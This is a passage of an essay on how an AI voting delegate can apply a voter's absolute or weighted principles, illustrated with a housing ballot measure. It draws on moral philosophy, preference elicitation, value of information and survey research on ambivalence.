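| Weighing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
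| Strict priority | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strict veto | No | No | No | both ruled out |
| Cap of 100 households | No | Yes | Yes | both ruled out |
| Side constraint | No | No | No | No |

A side constraint against helping to displace people is hard to apply to a vote, because it is unclear what counts as helping. One ballot among several million almost never decides the result, so a constraint that covers only what her own vote causes will almost never apply. If the constraint covers taking part in a joint decision, it applies to every yes vote on a measure that displaces someone.

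The voter might also restrict the constraint to intended harm. A developer could then argue that he never intended to evict anyone, since he would have been just as happy with empty buildings. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the same defence from a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering and says he was indifferent to whether the residents were innocent. Huemer thinks the defence must fail, because the pilot deliberately harmed people he had good reason to believe were innocent. By that standard, a developer who clears an occupied building deliberately forces its tenants out. Rent increases several streets away are more plausibly a side effect, so a constraint on intended harm might not cover them.

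### When the forbidden outcome is only possible

The discussion so far assumes that the forecasts are certain. But many measures carry only a chance of displacing anyone, and a rule against ever displacing people doesn't specify how to treat that risk. Huemer describes three policies for handling it.

Under zero tolerance, the voter rejects any measure with some chance of forcing a tenant out, and almost any choice carries some chance of that. A bond for school repairs might raise property taxes and lead a landlord to sell. She would have to reject the bond, and if voting No also risked forcing a tenant out, she could not accept that either.

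Giving displacement an infinite negative value fails as a way to program zero tolerance, as Martin Smith shows with an example. A doctor must treat a fatal disease with one of three drugs, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously use the safest, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs come out equally bad. Strict priority avoids this by keeping the risk of death as a separate number and comparing it first. But then the smallest difference in risk outweighs any difference in everything else.

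If the veto applies only to certain displacement, it never applies. No forecast is certain, including the forecast of 300 households.

That leaves a cut-off. The voter tolerates a risk below some probability t and refuses anything above it. Any particular figure looks arbitrary, but there is also a problem that no choice of figure removes. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, present it with two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, a different ten in each case, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may shoot someone who is trying to kill, but his principles absolutely forbid shooting someone who doesn't realise the danger. He thinks each skier has the same probability p of being innocent, independently of the other. The probability that at least one is innocent is

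1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

If the cut-off is 10 per cent and the chance p that each skier is innocent is 6 per cent, he may shoot either skier. But he may not shoot both, because the chance that he shoots at least one innocent person is then 11.6 per cent. If he instead judges each shot separately, he may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both, although the result and the 11.6 per cent risk are the same.

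Ballots can produce the same pattern. Suppose two towns each have a station measure with a 6 per cent chance of evicting tenants, and the risks are independent. A delegate with a 10 per cent cut-off can support both measures. If the legislature combines them into one measure, the delegate must vote no on the same buildings, because the combined risk is above 10 per cent. Smaller risks also add up past the cut-off, but over more votes. With a risk of 1 per cent per measure, the total passes 10 per cent at the eleventh yes vote and reaches about 95 per cent after 300.

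Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a rule cannot meet four conditions at once if it judges an act only by that act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. The conditions are that the rule always gives a verdict, forbids some acts that are not certain to breach a constraint, permits some acts that risk breaching one, and treats morally equivalent acts alike. The proof applies to cut-offs based on the expected number of victims, or on some other statistic, as well as to those based on probability. It does not apply to rules that compare the available options.

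### Replies to the problem of risk

One reply is to keep a running total of the risk. The marksman may shoot either skier, but shooting one uses up most of the risk he is allowed. Huemer objects that if punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong, this rule would end criminal punishment. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the total over millions of trials would go far past it, and the state would have to stop punishing anyone. If each jury kept its own total instead, one might convict at 95 per cent certainty while another, having already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence, would need 99 per cent.

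A running total is less strange for a voter with one delegate, because the votes are all hers and there are fewer of them. But it makes her vote depend on the order in which proposals come up. A mediocre proposal in spring could use up the allowance that a much better one needs in autumn. She would also have to specify when the total resets to zero.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Enoch and two colleagues instead propose a limit on the risk to each potential victim. Neither skier faces more than a 6 per cent risk of being wrongly shot, so the marksman may shoot both. By the same reasoning, the voter may support station measures in two different towns, but perhaps not two that threaten the same tenants. Huemer objects that this rule favours spreading harm by chance. Suppose one measure is certain to evict 300 households, which officials will choose by lot from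 6,000. Each household faces a 5 per cent risk, so the measure passes a 10 per cent limit. Another measure, with an 11 per cent chance of evicting a single household, fails, although few people who care about tenants would prefer the first.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a rule for AI systems that takes the size of the harm into account. The system calculates how seriously each act is expected to breach a duty, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number n, and chooses the act with the smallest rounded breach. If acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value. For the voter, the breach could be the expected number of displaced households, rounded to the nearest ten. A 1 per cent chance of displacing 300 households gives an expected figure of 3, which rounds to zero, so she decides by her other principles. A 1 per cent chance of displacing 3,000 gives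 30, so she votes no if rejecting the measure would displace nobody. A rule that ignored every 1 per cent risk would treat the two measures alike.

Someone could evade the rule by splitting one large risk into many small ones. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a person has already taken some risk, but this again requires a running total. The rule can also favour an act that would be wrong however the facts turned out. Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, is aiming a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people. If an empty one is next, pulling it only frightens her. He ought not to pull the trigger in either case. Before he knows which chamber is next, however, the 1 per cent risk of killing can round to zero, and the chance of saving many people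 becomes a reason to pull it. Barrington argues that agents of this kind are not irrational. Still, a delegate that follows the rule could recommend a yes when the voter would want a no in every possible case.

Martin Smith would ignore some risks because their outcomes would be abnormal, regardless of probability. An eviction that could happen only if officials defied a court order would be abnormal, but an eviction by lot presumably would not be, even if it were very unlikely, because the draw has to pick somebody. This approach handles the lottery better than a limit for each household does, though the delegate must then judge what is normal in the housing market. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* tries to answer three objections to the theory from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson.

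Ordinary numbers can also represent an absolute principle if the value of everything else has an upper limit. Suppose new homes can add at most 100 points in total, and displacing anyone subtracts 1,000. The voter then never accepts a proposal that is certain to displace someone. A 6 per cent chance of displacement subtracts 60 points, which enough homes can outweigh, but a 10 per cent chance subtracts 100, the most that any number of homes can add. Weights failed to represent her principle earlier because each extra home added as much value as the last.

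This approach also handles the pair of station measures. Together they would lose 120 points and gain at most 100, so she should support only one of them. Once one measure has provided most of the available value, the other has little to add, so this isn't paradoxical. But, as Martin Smith objects, the general strategy values some people's wellbeing less than others'. Here the last family to get a home would count for almost nothing.

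Huemer prefers to give up absolute principles. If displacement that is certain has a finite weight W, a probability p of displacement has weight p × W. On the voter's earlier figures, displacing 300 households was as bad as losing 14,000 homes, so a 6 per cent chance of it is as bad as losing 840. This approach is consistent, and Huemer counts Ross's theory among those that allow it. But it means that enough homes would justify displacement, and she had said "never". A delegate can show her the problems "never" causes when outcomes are uncertain, but only she can decide to give it up.

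### When two protected principles clash

Suppose the voter has a second protected value, R, that no one should have to sleep on the street. The measure would also pay for rooms for 80 people who now sleep rough near the stations and will stay on the street if it fails. Voting yes breaches T and voting no breaches R, so giving each principle a veto rules out both options. This is a tragic trade-off, a choice in which two protected values conflict and one must be breached.

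A veto may rule out every option. It does here, so the voter has nothing left to choose between using their other principles. Abstaining doesn't help if the voter cares about what happens to the tenants and the rough sleepers, because the measure will pass or fail anyway.

The clash arises only because R forbids leaving people on the street. If R only forbade *putting* them there, the person could vote no without breaching any of her principles. When a no vote keeps things as they are, it usually satisfies principles that only restrict a person's own actions, so her principles rarely rule out both votes unless at least one of them also forbids inaction.

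The delegate could look for the smaller breach. Lee-Stronach distinguishes an absolutism that forbids an act because of what it is from one that forbids it because of how it compares with the alternatives. If the voter only has to avoid doing more wrong than necessary, at least one option remains open to her. The comparison is straightforward when both breaches are of the same kind, as when 300 households lose their homes under Yes and 500 under No. But to decide whether displacing 300 households is worse than leaving 80 people on the street, the delegate needs a ranking of T and R, or an exchange rate between them, which she refused to give when she protected both. Taking one from her other answers and voting on it would be silent value completion.

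Always choosing the smaller breach can also be too strict. Suppose every available plan displaces people, and one displaces 300 households while another displaces 301 but adds 10,000 more homes. Barrington's rounding treats the two plans as tied on T, and the extra homes decide. (With other figures it might not, since 304 and 306 round to different tens.)

### What the delegate has to find out

The principle "No one should force out a sitting tenant" leaves out most of what a delegate needs to apply it as an absolute rule.

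The delegate first has to know what T covers, including whether a subtenant or a lodger counts as a sitting tenant and whether a rent increase can count as force. It also has to know whether T limits only what the voter supports or also what she allows to happen. If 500 households would lose their homes without the measure, the delegate should oppose it if T limits only what she supports, but support it if T is a rule about minimising evictions.

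Any threshold has two parts, the number of households evicted and the probability of eviction. A voter who would accept one eviction for 20,000 homes has a different rule from one who would refuse a certain eviction but accept a 1 per cent chance of one. If a voter limits the probability, her delegate also has to ask whether the limit applies to each measure, each household or all her votes in a year.

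Cases are the easiest way to find exceptions. The delegate might ask her about a building that inspectors have declared unsafe, or a tenant who wants to take the compensation and go. Her answers narrow T in the way Richardson describes, but she now chooses the exceptions herself. She might settle on this version: "I won't support a measure that makes renters leave their homes, unless the building is unsafe or they get a similar flat nearby at the same rent. I can accept a 1 per cent chance that it goes wrong, counting each measure separately." On that version she votes no on both the original measure and the amended one, because they offer the tenants money but not a flat.

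## Deciding with incomplete weights, and when a question is worth asking

A voter who treats T as absolute has to explain what the rule covers, while one who is willing to trade it against other things has to supply weights. Few people will give an AI delegate the complete set of weights used in the swing-weighting example. But the delegate can decide without it if every set of weights that fits what the voter has said leads to the same vote.

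### Admissible weights and supported verdicts

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, built a ranking method on this idea. The decision-maker compares a few options in pairs and says which she prefers. The method keeps every additive value function that reproduces her answers. Older methods of the same family picked only one, although many others usually fit just as well. One option is *necessarily* at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every function that fits her answers, and *possibly* at least as good if it does so on at least one.

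*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that compare two texts on several criteria. The paper uses weights instead of whole functions, which suits the housing vote. A set of weights is admissible if it is consistent with what the person has said so far. A supported verdict is a recommendation that holds under every admissible set.

Suppose the delegate knows that H is worth 100 points and L is worth 40, but knows nothing about T. It describes two trades to the voter, both leaving zoning with the localities. She would accept the displacement of 300 households for 18,000 homes, but not for 6,000. At 200 homes per point, 18,000 homes are worth 90 points and 6,000 are worth 30, so T is between 30 and 90.

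To see whether this is enough, the delegate takes the difference D between the value of Yes and the value of No, and finds its smallest and largest values over all admissible weights:

- If the smallest D is above zero, it votes yes.
- If the largest D is below zero, it votes no.
- Otherwise the voter's statements do not support a verdict.

Here D = 100 − (40 + T) = 60 − T, which ranges from +30 when T is 30 to −30 when T is 90, so no verdict is supported. The amended measure displaces 60 households, and the same two answers are enough to decide it. If each household counts equally, the tenants' side is now worth between 6 and 18 points and D ranges from +54 to +42, so the delegate can vote yes without asking another question.

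When several weights are unknown, the delegate only has to check D at the corners of the admissible set, because D is a weighted sum. Suppose the voter has only ranked the three swings (H first, then T, then L). The corners are all the weight on H, half each on H and T, and a third on each principle. D is 1, 0 and −1/3 at these corners, so her ranking alone doesn't settle the original measure.

If the voter has said nothing about trade-offs, every set of weights is admissible. A verdict is then supported only when one option is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one, which by definition never happens when principles conflict. Any vote on a conflict therefore needs a further premise about how much one principle counts against another. Pan and colleagues allow an evaluator to add such a premise if it declares it, which they call explicit completion. For example, giving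 the principles equal weight in the housing vote means counting those on each side, and No wins two to one. The voter can object to a declared premise, but many of the language models that Pan and colleagues tested picked winners without declaring one.

### Hidden assumptions and contradictory answers

The supported yes on the amended measure assumes that the first household displaced matters exactly as much as the three hundredth, which the voter never confirmed. Greco and colleagues instead allow any curve on which a better outcome never scores lower. The first 60 households could then account for anywhere from hardly any to nearly all of the harm of displacing 300, so displacing 60 could subtract anywhere from 0 to 90 points. D would range from +60 to −30, and the yes would no longer be supported. It is supported again if she agrees to one more statement, that displacing 60 households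 is at most half as bad as displacing 300, because the loss is then at most 45 points and Yes wins by at least 15.

Curves also explain some answers that look contradictory. The voter accepted displacing 300 households for 18,000 homes. Suppose she then refuses to displace 100 households for 10,000 homes. Her answers are consistent if she thinks the first 100 evictions break up a neighbourhood and the next 200 add little harm. For example, the first 100 might count for 60 points against a proposal and all 300 for 80. If the harm instead rose in proportion to the number of households, her answers would conflict, because displacing 100 would count for at most 30 points against the proposal and 10,000 homes are worth 50.

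No curve fits her answers if she refuses to displace 100 households for *19,000* homes, since that trade is better on both counts than the one she accepted. Greco and colleagues list the likely explanations: her preferences don't have an additive form, she made a mistake, or her preferences are unstable or involve a criterion she hasn't mentioned. For example, she may have heard that the 100 households were in sheltered housing for the elderly. Their method searches for the smallest sets of answers she could withdraw to make the rest consistent, and lets her choose among them. Here, withdrawing either answer would work. A delegate that compromised between the two answers without asking her would get a usable number but wouldn't learn about the sheltered housing.

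### What an answer is worth

When her statements don't support a verdict, the delegate can ask for more. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer to a question before deciding. If v is a vote, a is an answer and V is the value of the result to the voter, then

value of asking = E over a [ max over v of E(V | v, a) ] − max over v of E(V | v)

The first term is the expected value of the best vote once the delegate has the answer, averaged over the answers she might give. The second is the expected value of the best vote without that answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for AI assistants that receive vague requests.

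Suppose the delegate considers every value of T between 30 and 90 equally likely. The average is 60, so if it has to vote now, it expects 100 points from voting yes and 40 + 60 = 100 from voting no. If it learns T first, half the time T is below 60, and it votes yes and gets 100. The other half, T is above 60, and it votes no and gets 40 + T, which averages 115. The overall average is 107.5, so a truthful answer is worth 7.5 points more than voting now, or 1,500 homes at her rate.

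She doesn't have to state a number for T. The delegate can ask whether she would accept 300 displaced households for 12,000 homes, which is the break-even point of 60. Her answer is worth the full 7.5 points because it determines how she should vote. The same question with 16,000 homes is worth only about 4.2 points. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proved more generally that when the unknown values are independent of one another, the most useful dividing line is always at a point where two courses of action tie.

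Chajewska and colleagues point out that people answer least reliably when a question falls close to their own point of indifference. Those mistakes do limited damage here. If the voter's T is 62 and she mistakenly accepts the trade at 60, the delegate votes yes and she loses two points. Careless answers do more harm. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives every answer a fixed chance of being wrong. If the voter misreads the break-even question one time in five, whatever her T, the value of asking it drops from 7.5 points to 4.5.

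For a single measure, asking her the break-even question is nearly the same as asking her how to vote. The 12,000 homes are the 20,000 minus the 8,000 that local control is worth to her. But the break-even question spares her from thinking about zoning, and her answer also helps with the next measure that displaces anyone. The 7.5 points don't include that later benefit.

Some questions aren't worth asking, however little the delegate knows. Suppose T is 70 and L could be anywhere from 35 to 45. The score for No is then between 105 and 115, while the score for Yes is 100. No wins for every value of L in that range, so asking about L can't change this vote.

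A delegate that asks only useful questions may need few of them. Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on a decision model with 108 possible outcomes, using the utilities of 51 pregnant women who had been interviewed about prenatal diagnosis for an earlier study. At each step the program chose the question with the highest value of information, and it stopped once the expected loss from its current recommendation was small enough. With the looser of two limits on that loss, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the worst case took 16 questions and the largest loss was 0.28. The answers came from the recorded utilities, so the test did not account for fatigue or inconsistency. The researchers note that in real interviews a significant percentage of people give inconsistent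 answers even after training.

The program also needed starting probabilities, which it estimated from the other women in the database. A delegate could do the same with a survey of voters. This seems harmless for choosing which question to ask her, since a bad guess wastes a minute of her time. It is harder to defend using the estimates to decide the vote, because the delegate would be guessing her view of tenants from other people's views.

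### The cost of interrupting

Every question takes time and attention. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how software should account for this, using a Microsoft program called LookOut. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but asking is worse than doing what the person wants, so there are two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the first, asks between the two, and acts above the second.

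A vote has the same structure. Suppose a wrong vote is ten times as bad for the voter as an interruption, and that her answer would settle the matter. Then the delegate should ask whenever it puts the probability that she wants a yes between 10 and 90 per cent, and otherwise vote on its best guess. This rule treats all wrong votes as equally bad, whereas the value-of-information formula counts a wrong vote near a tie as a small loss. Even at 92 per cent, a vote on the best guess is not a supported verdict, so the delegate should tell her that it guessed.

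Horvitz's thresholds change with the circumstances. The more absorbed the user is in other work, the worse an unwanted action is, so the threshold for LookOut to act rises. If the user is in a hurry, a failure to help is worse, so the threshold falls. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that a second question in a row about the same outcome burdens a person less than a return to a subject they have left, so a delegate might ask all its questions about tenants in one sitting.

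There is no obvious way to compare 7.5 points with a minute of the voter's time. The points measure what is at stake if her vote decides the result, which almost never happens in a state election. Multiplied by the probability that it does, they would hardly justify a single question. But she probably wants the vote cast in her name to reflect what she thinks even if it changes nothing, and only she can say how much that matters to her. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. The voter could similarly tell her delegate to ask at most five questions per election, and none worth less than 5 points. The delegate would then ask the break-even question if it expected a careful answer, but not if it expected her to misread it one time in five.

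### When one question is not enough

A delegate that values each question separately can miss questions that are worth asking together. Suppose L is either 20 or 40, T is either 48 or 68, and the delegate considers all four combinations equally likely. On average L and T total 88 points, so Yes is ahead by 12. Learning only that L is 40 raises the expected total for No to 98, as does learning only that T is 68. Yes still wins in both cases, so each question alone has a value of zero. But if L is 40 and T is 68, No wins by 108 to 100. That happens a quarter of the time, so asking both questions is worth 2 points.

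In an example from Boutilier, a user likes two of six possible outcomes very much and hardly values the other four. The six are arranged in a ring, and the two she likes are neighbours, but the system doesn't know which pair it is. It can choose a gamble that gives an even chance of each outcome in a neighbouring pair, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. Without questions, a gamble is worth about 0.35. If the system asks about one outcome and learns that she likes it, the best gamble rises to about 0.73, which is still below the safe option. A system that looks only one question ahead therefore always takes the safe option without asking anything, even though a second answer can identify the pair and raise the gamble to about 0.95.

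Boutilier's remedy is to plan whole sequences of questions and do most of the computation in advance. His early version sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because its estimates were rough. A delegate with one ballot measure can use a simpler safeguard, which is to check the range of D. In the example with two unknown weights, D runs from +32 to −8. Because D could be positive or negative, the decision is still open even though no single question appears to have any value, and the delegate can then check pairs of questions. It can also stop early if the first answer settles the decision. For example, if L is 20, Yes wins whatever T is.

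### Choosing without probabilities

The delegate may have no basis for saying how likely each value of T is. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use regret instead of probabilities. A vote's regret under a given set of weights is how much worse it is than the best vote under those weights. Its maximum regret is its largest regret over all admissible weights, and the minimax regret rule chooses the vote with the smallest maximum regret.

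With T between 30 and 90, a yes vote could lose up to 30 points (if T is 90), and so could a no vote (if T is 30), so the rule doesn't favor either. Suppose the voter adds that she would refuse to displace 300 households for 8,000 homes, which raises the lower limit for T to 40. The maximum regret of a no vote falls to 20, while that of a yes vote stays at 30, so the rule selects no. Her statements still don't establish which vote is better, but the delegate can tell her that a no vote is at most 20 points, or 4,000 homes, worse than a yes vote.

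This guarantee depends only on the two ends of the range. If she lowered the upper limit from 90 to 75, the maximum regret of Yes would fall to 15 and the rule would switch to Yes, even if she had never thought T was very likely to be above 75. Minimax regret is a cautious way to break a deadlock, but its result is not evidence of what she prefers.

The delegate can also use regret to choose questions, but Wang and Boutilier found a problem with the most cautious method. If the delegate values a question by the reduction in regret that it guarantees, it can find no question worth asking. In the example where L is 20 or 40 and T is 48 or 68, voting yes has a maximum regret of 8. Learning that L is 20 would reduce that to zero, but learning that L is 40 would leave it at 8, so the guaranteed reduction is zero. The same is true of T. Wang and Boutilier get better results by weighting each possible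 reduction by the probability of the answer that produces it. This requires probabilities again, but only for choosing questions.

### Decide, ask or report

Together, these methods form a procedure for handling a principle the person is willing to trade off against others. If she might hold T as a veto, the delegate has to find out first whether she does, because no range of finite weights includes a veto.

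1. Work out the admissible weights from what the person has said. If nothing fits, show her the answers that clash.
2. Find the smallest and largest D. If both have the same sign, cast that vote.
3. If they don't, look for a question, or a short series of questions, whose answers could change the vote. Ask if the expected improvement exceeds the cost to her, then return to step 1.
4. If no question is worth the trouble, or she doesn't reply before the deadline, report the conflict and leave the vote to her, or use a default she chose in advance.

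Her default might be to abstain, to keep the status quo, to follow a tenants' union she trusts, or to minimise maximum regret. Any of these lets the delegate settle her vote without inventing a trade-off when the conflict is unresolved, provided she chose the default and the delegate reports using it. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The equivalent for a delegate is a short note: "Your vote is yes if you accept displacing 300 households to get 12,000 homes, and no if you don't."

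A supported verdict can still be wrong, because the delegate may be applying her weights to its own scores, such as its judgement that the measure takes away *all* local control. Pan and colleagues found that disagreement with human raters rose sharply when they replaced each rater's own scores on the criteria with other people's, even though they applied the decision rule exactly.

### Whether the person has an answer to give

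The figure of 7.5 points assumes that T has a definite value between 30 and 90, which the voter knows and the delegate doesn't. But the voter may have no definite value for T. The range could describe her own indecision, and the arithmetic for D would be the same.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in a 1986 book that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values against each other, and that they can do so rationally. On his view the act only has to be "admissible", not optimal. Roughly, an act is admissible if at least one ranking the person has not ruled out puts it first. With T between 30 and 90, both votes are admissible, so the voter would not be irrational to cast either.

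On Levi's view, she may act without a complete ranking, but it doesn't follow that her delegate may cast either of the two admissible votes. If the delegate picks one, it makes a choice that she could have made and didn't. Unless she told it to pick, step 4 still applies.

*Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* (Maden, 2025) describes a different account. Chang argues that some choices are hard because neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". The voter who couldn't say whether 14,000 homes made up for 300 displaced households, and still couldn't at 14,100, seems to face this kind of choice. Chang thinks a person can still commit to one option, and in doing so partly decide what kind of person to be.

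Perhaps the voter just doesn't know enough. She may have only a dim idea of what displacement does to a family, and a margin of error in her judgement would explain why 100 extra homes don't settle the question. Ignorance surely explains some hard choices, but Chang's counterexample is someone deciding whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to her. Nobody is in a better position to judge, yet she may be unable to rank them, and a slightly better coffee may not help. John Broome's alternative explanation is that "better than" is vague in the way "tall" is, so in some cases it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that one option is better.

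For a delegate, the dispute matters most when the voter answers "I can't say". If she lacks information, the delegate should tell her where displaced tenants usually end up, since that could help her. If Chang or Broome is right, no further fact will produce a T. Asking can still make sense because she might decide when asked, but the value-of-information formula doesn't measure what such a decision is worth to her.

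Psychologists have reason to think this is common. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, Carenini and Poole cite many studies in which people's decision making was "inherently adaptive and constructive", meaning they work out their preferences while deciding. The medical interviews also give evidence of this. Chajewska and colleagues report that different ways of asking produce very different utilities for the same person, and that even the order in which an interviewer varies the numbers affects the result.

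A delegate can test for this by approaching the same trade from both ends. Suppose the delegate starts at 2,000 homes and raises the number, and she first accepts the displacement of 300 households at 9,000. A week later the delegate starts at 20,000 and lowers the number, and she stops accepting at 16,000. The two answers put T at 45 and at 80. It is safer to treat every value from 45 to 80 as admissible, which leaves D between +15 and −20 and the vote unresolved. Averaging the two would give 62.5 and a narrow no, a view she never expressed. Greco and colleagues also let people grade their statements by confidence. If she is certain that T lies between 30 and 90 but only fairly sure that it is above 65, the delegate can report that her less certain statement implies a no, but that the certain one alone does not settle the vote.

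Leaving T open can lead to votes that are each admissible but together make things worse by the person's own principles. Suppose one measure would displace 300 households and add 10,000 homes, and another would save 300 other households from displacement but cancel 14,000 planned homes. Neither affects local control. The first is worth 50 − T and the second T − 70, so with T between 30 and 90, a yes vote on each is admissible on its own. But no single set of weights supports both votes, because together the measures are worth −20 whatever T is. If both pass, the second saves as many households as the first displaces, and the state has 4,000 fewer homes.

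Critics use cases like this to argue that a rational person must have complete preferences. A delegate can avoid the loss without complete preferences by checking each new vote together with the ones it has already cast. If the voter made the first trade herself, the delegate can ask whether it may treat T as below 50 from then on. If she agrees, it votes no the second time. If the first vote came from a default, it isn't evidence about T, and the delegate should only make sure that the two votes together don't guarantee a loss.

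## How well stated principles and weights predict people's choices

A delegate that works with weights, vetoes or break-even points calculates from what the voter tells it, for example that localities should decide land use, or that sparing 300 households is worth 14,000 homes to her. The result is only as good as the match between people's general statements and their choices in particular cases. Political scientists have measured that match for principles, and decision researchers for weights.

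### Agreement that disappears in particular cases

For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed one per cent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and in Tallahassee, Florida. They read out five general statements, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy," and between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each. They also read out ten specific statements, worded so that the general principles implied one correct answer to each. Agreement among respondents did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten.

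One of the ten statements was that only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects. Majorities in both cities agreed, including 75.8 per cent of the highly educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent of those in Tallahassee. Majorities in both cities also thought people should stop a legally elected Communist mayor from taking office. In Tallahassee, 42 per cent said a Black candidate should not be allowed to run for mayor. If the general principles were about as popular there as in the whole sample, more than a third of the Tallahassee voters must have accepted a principle and rejected its application in the same interview.

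Prothro and Grigg used a syllogism to derive the correct answer on who should vote in the referendum. Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, so they should have a vote. An AI delegate could easily reason the same way from a voter's list of principles. If it had done so in these two cities, it would have voted against the stated wishes of most of the people it represented.

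The interviews don't establish why people gave up the principle. A voter who wanted to limit the referendum to taxpayers may have weighed equality against a second principle, perhaps that those who pay should decide. He may have thought that equal influence applies to choosing mayors but not to borrowing money, which Richardson would call a specification. Or he may not have noticed that the two statements were related, and might have changed his answer if someone had pointed it out. Prothro and Grigg concede that differing interpretations of the questions "undoubtedly influenced the results", and they infer that people who would deny Communists a platform were reacting to Communism rather than to free speech. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputes the study's theory and evidence.

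The specific answers were not a reliable guide to conduct either. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to obstruct him. So when a person's general principle and specific answer disagree, a delegate should not simply discard the principle and trust the answer, but has reason to ask the person about the conflict.

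### Reasons on both sides

Prothro and Grigg recorded only agreement and disagreement. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, asked people to say what was on their minds. They used a pilot for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey. The pilot reached 457 people by telephone in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. In three questions, people chose between a government guarantee of a good standard of living and letting each person get ahead alone, between government aid to Black Americans and self-reliance, and between more public services and fewer.

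Half of the respondents heard each question and had to say what came to mind about each side before answering. The other half answered first and then explained what they had been thinking. Coders sorted the remarks by the side of the issue they favoured. Zaller and Feldman measured conflict by pairing opposed remarks, so someone who gave three reasons for more services and two against had a conflict score of two.

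Within a single interview, about 30 per cent of people gave one such pair and another 10 per cent or so gave two or more. Over both interviews, about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side. Some of that increase must come from having more time to talk. But a delegate that interviewed these people only once would have missed the conflict in many of those who later showed it.

In *The Political Culture of Ambivalence* (1992), Feldman and Zaller used the same survey to study the principles behind the answers. Supporters of welfare programmes were more conflicted than opponents. The supporters wanted to help those in need, but many of them also believed in self-reliance and distrusted big government. Opponents could appeal to both self-reliance and limited government, since both principles counted against welfare. A delegate that hears someone say "people should stand on their own feet"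 therefore can't infer that the person would vote against welfare, because many supporters would say it too.

These results are consistent with voters adding up competing considerations, but Zaller and Feldman thought the evidence favoured a different explanation, in which a single consideration dominates at that moment and determines the answer. They called the evidence inconclusive. If they are right, a voter asked about the housing measure in the week her neighbour gets an eviction notice may answer from T alone, and a delegate that treats her answer as a weighted sum will give T too many points. Asking her again a month later is an easy way to check. Their data are a poor test of how often answers change, since the interviews were close together and few people changed sides.

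Gainous, who writes about social welfare attitudes, contrasts two ways to detect this kind of conflict. One is to ask people whether they feel torn, and the other is to infer it from their other answers, which is called the operative approach. The operative approach suits a delegate that already has a list of the person's principles, but it can produce false alarms, because a person who accepts two opposing considerations may have settled long ago which matters more.

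### Value conflict as unpredictability

R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm looked for conflict in the spread of people's answers. An ordinary statistical model of a yes-or-no question assumes that everyone's answer contains the same amount of random variation. Alvarez and Brehm let the variation depend on whether a person's beliefs conflict. In their model, called heteroskedastic probit, the probability of a yes is

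P(yes) = Φ(xβ / σ), with σ = exp(zγ)

Here xβ adds up the factors that push the person towards yes or no, z contains the signs of conflict, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If xβ and σ are both 1, the person says yes with a probability of 84 per cent. With xβ still at 1, the probability falls to 69 per cent if conflict doubles σ and to 60 per cent if σ reaches 4, so conflict makes the answer harder to predict by moving the probability towards 50 per cent.

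Alvarez and Brehm (1993) tested this on abortion with the 1988 General Social Survey, a large American survey, and reported that the results confirmed their model. The published version, *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995), used the 1982 survey. Respondents said whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in each of seven circumstances, ranging from serious danger to her health to any reason at all. The model predicted people's answers less well when their beliefs conflicted.

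A larger σ has two possible meanings. Each conflicted person may be wavering, and would answer differently next week. Or they may all be steady but have settled the same conflict in different ways, some for the woman's choice and some for the fetus. A single survey can't separate these cases, because a statistician who doesn't observe people's weights sees the same scatter in both. The difference matters to a delegate, who can learn a steady person's answer by asking once, whereas a wavering person has to decide first. Repeated interviews could help to tell the cases apart, but *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) reports that the evidence on whether ambivalent opinions are less stable is mixed.

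The estimates also depend on modeling σ correctly, and can vary with the software and its starting values. R Documentation's *AbortionAmbivalence* lists two reanalyses of the abortion data, one by Altman and McDonald on numerical accuracy and one by Keele and Park on interpreting the results.

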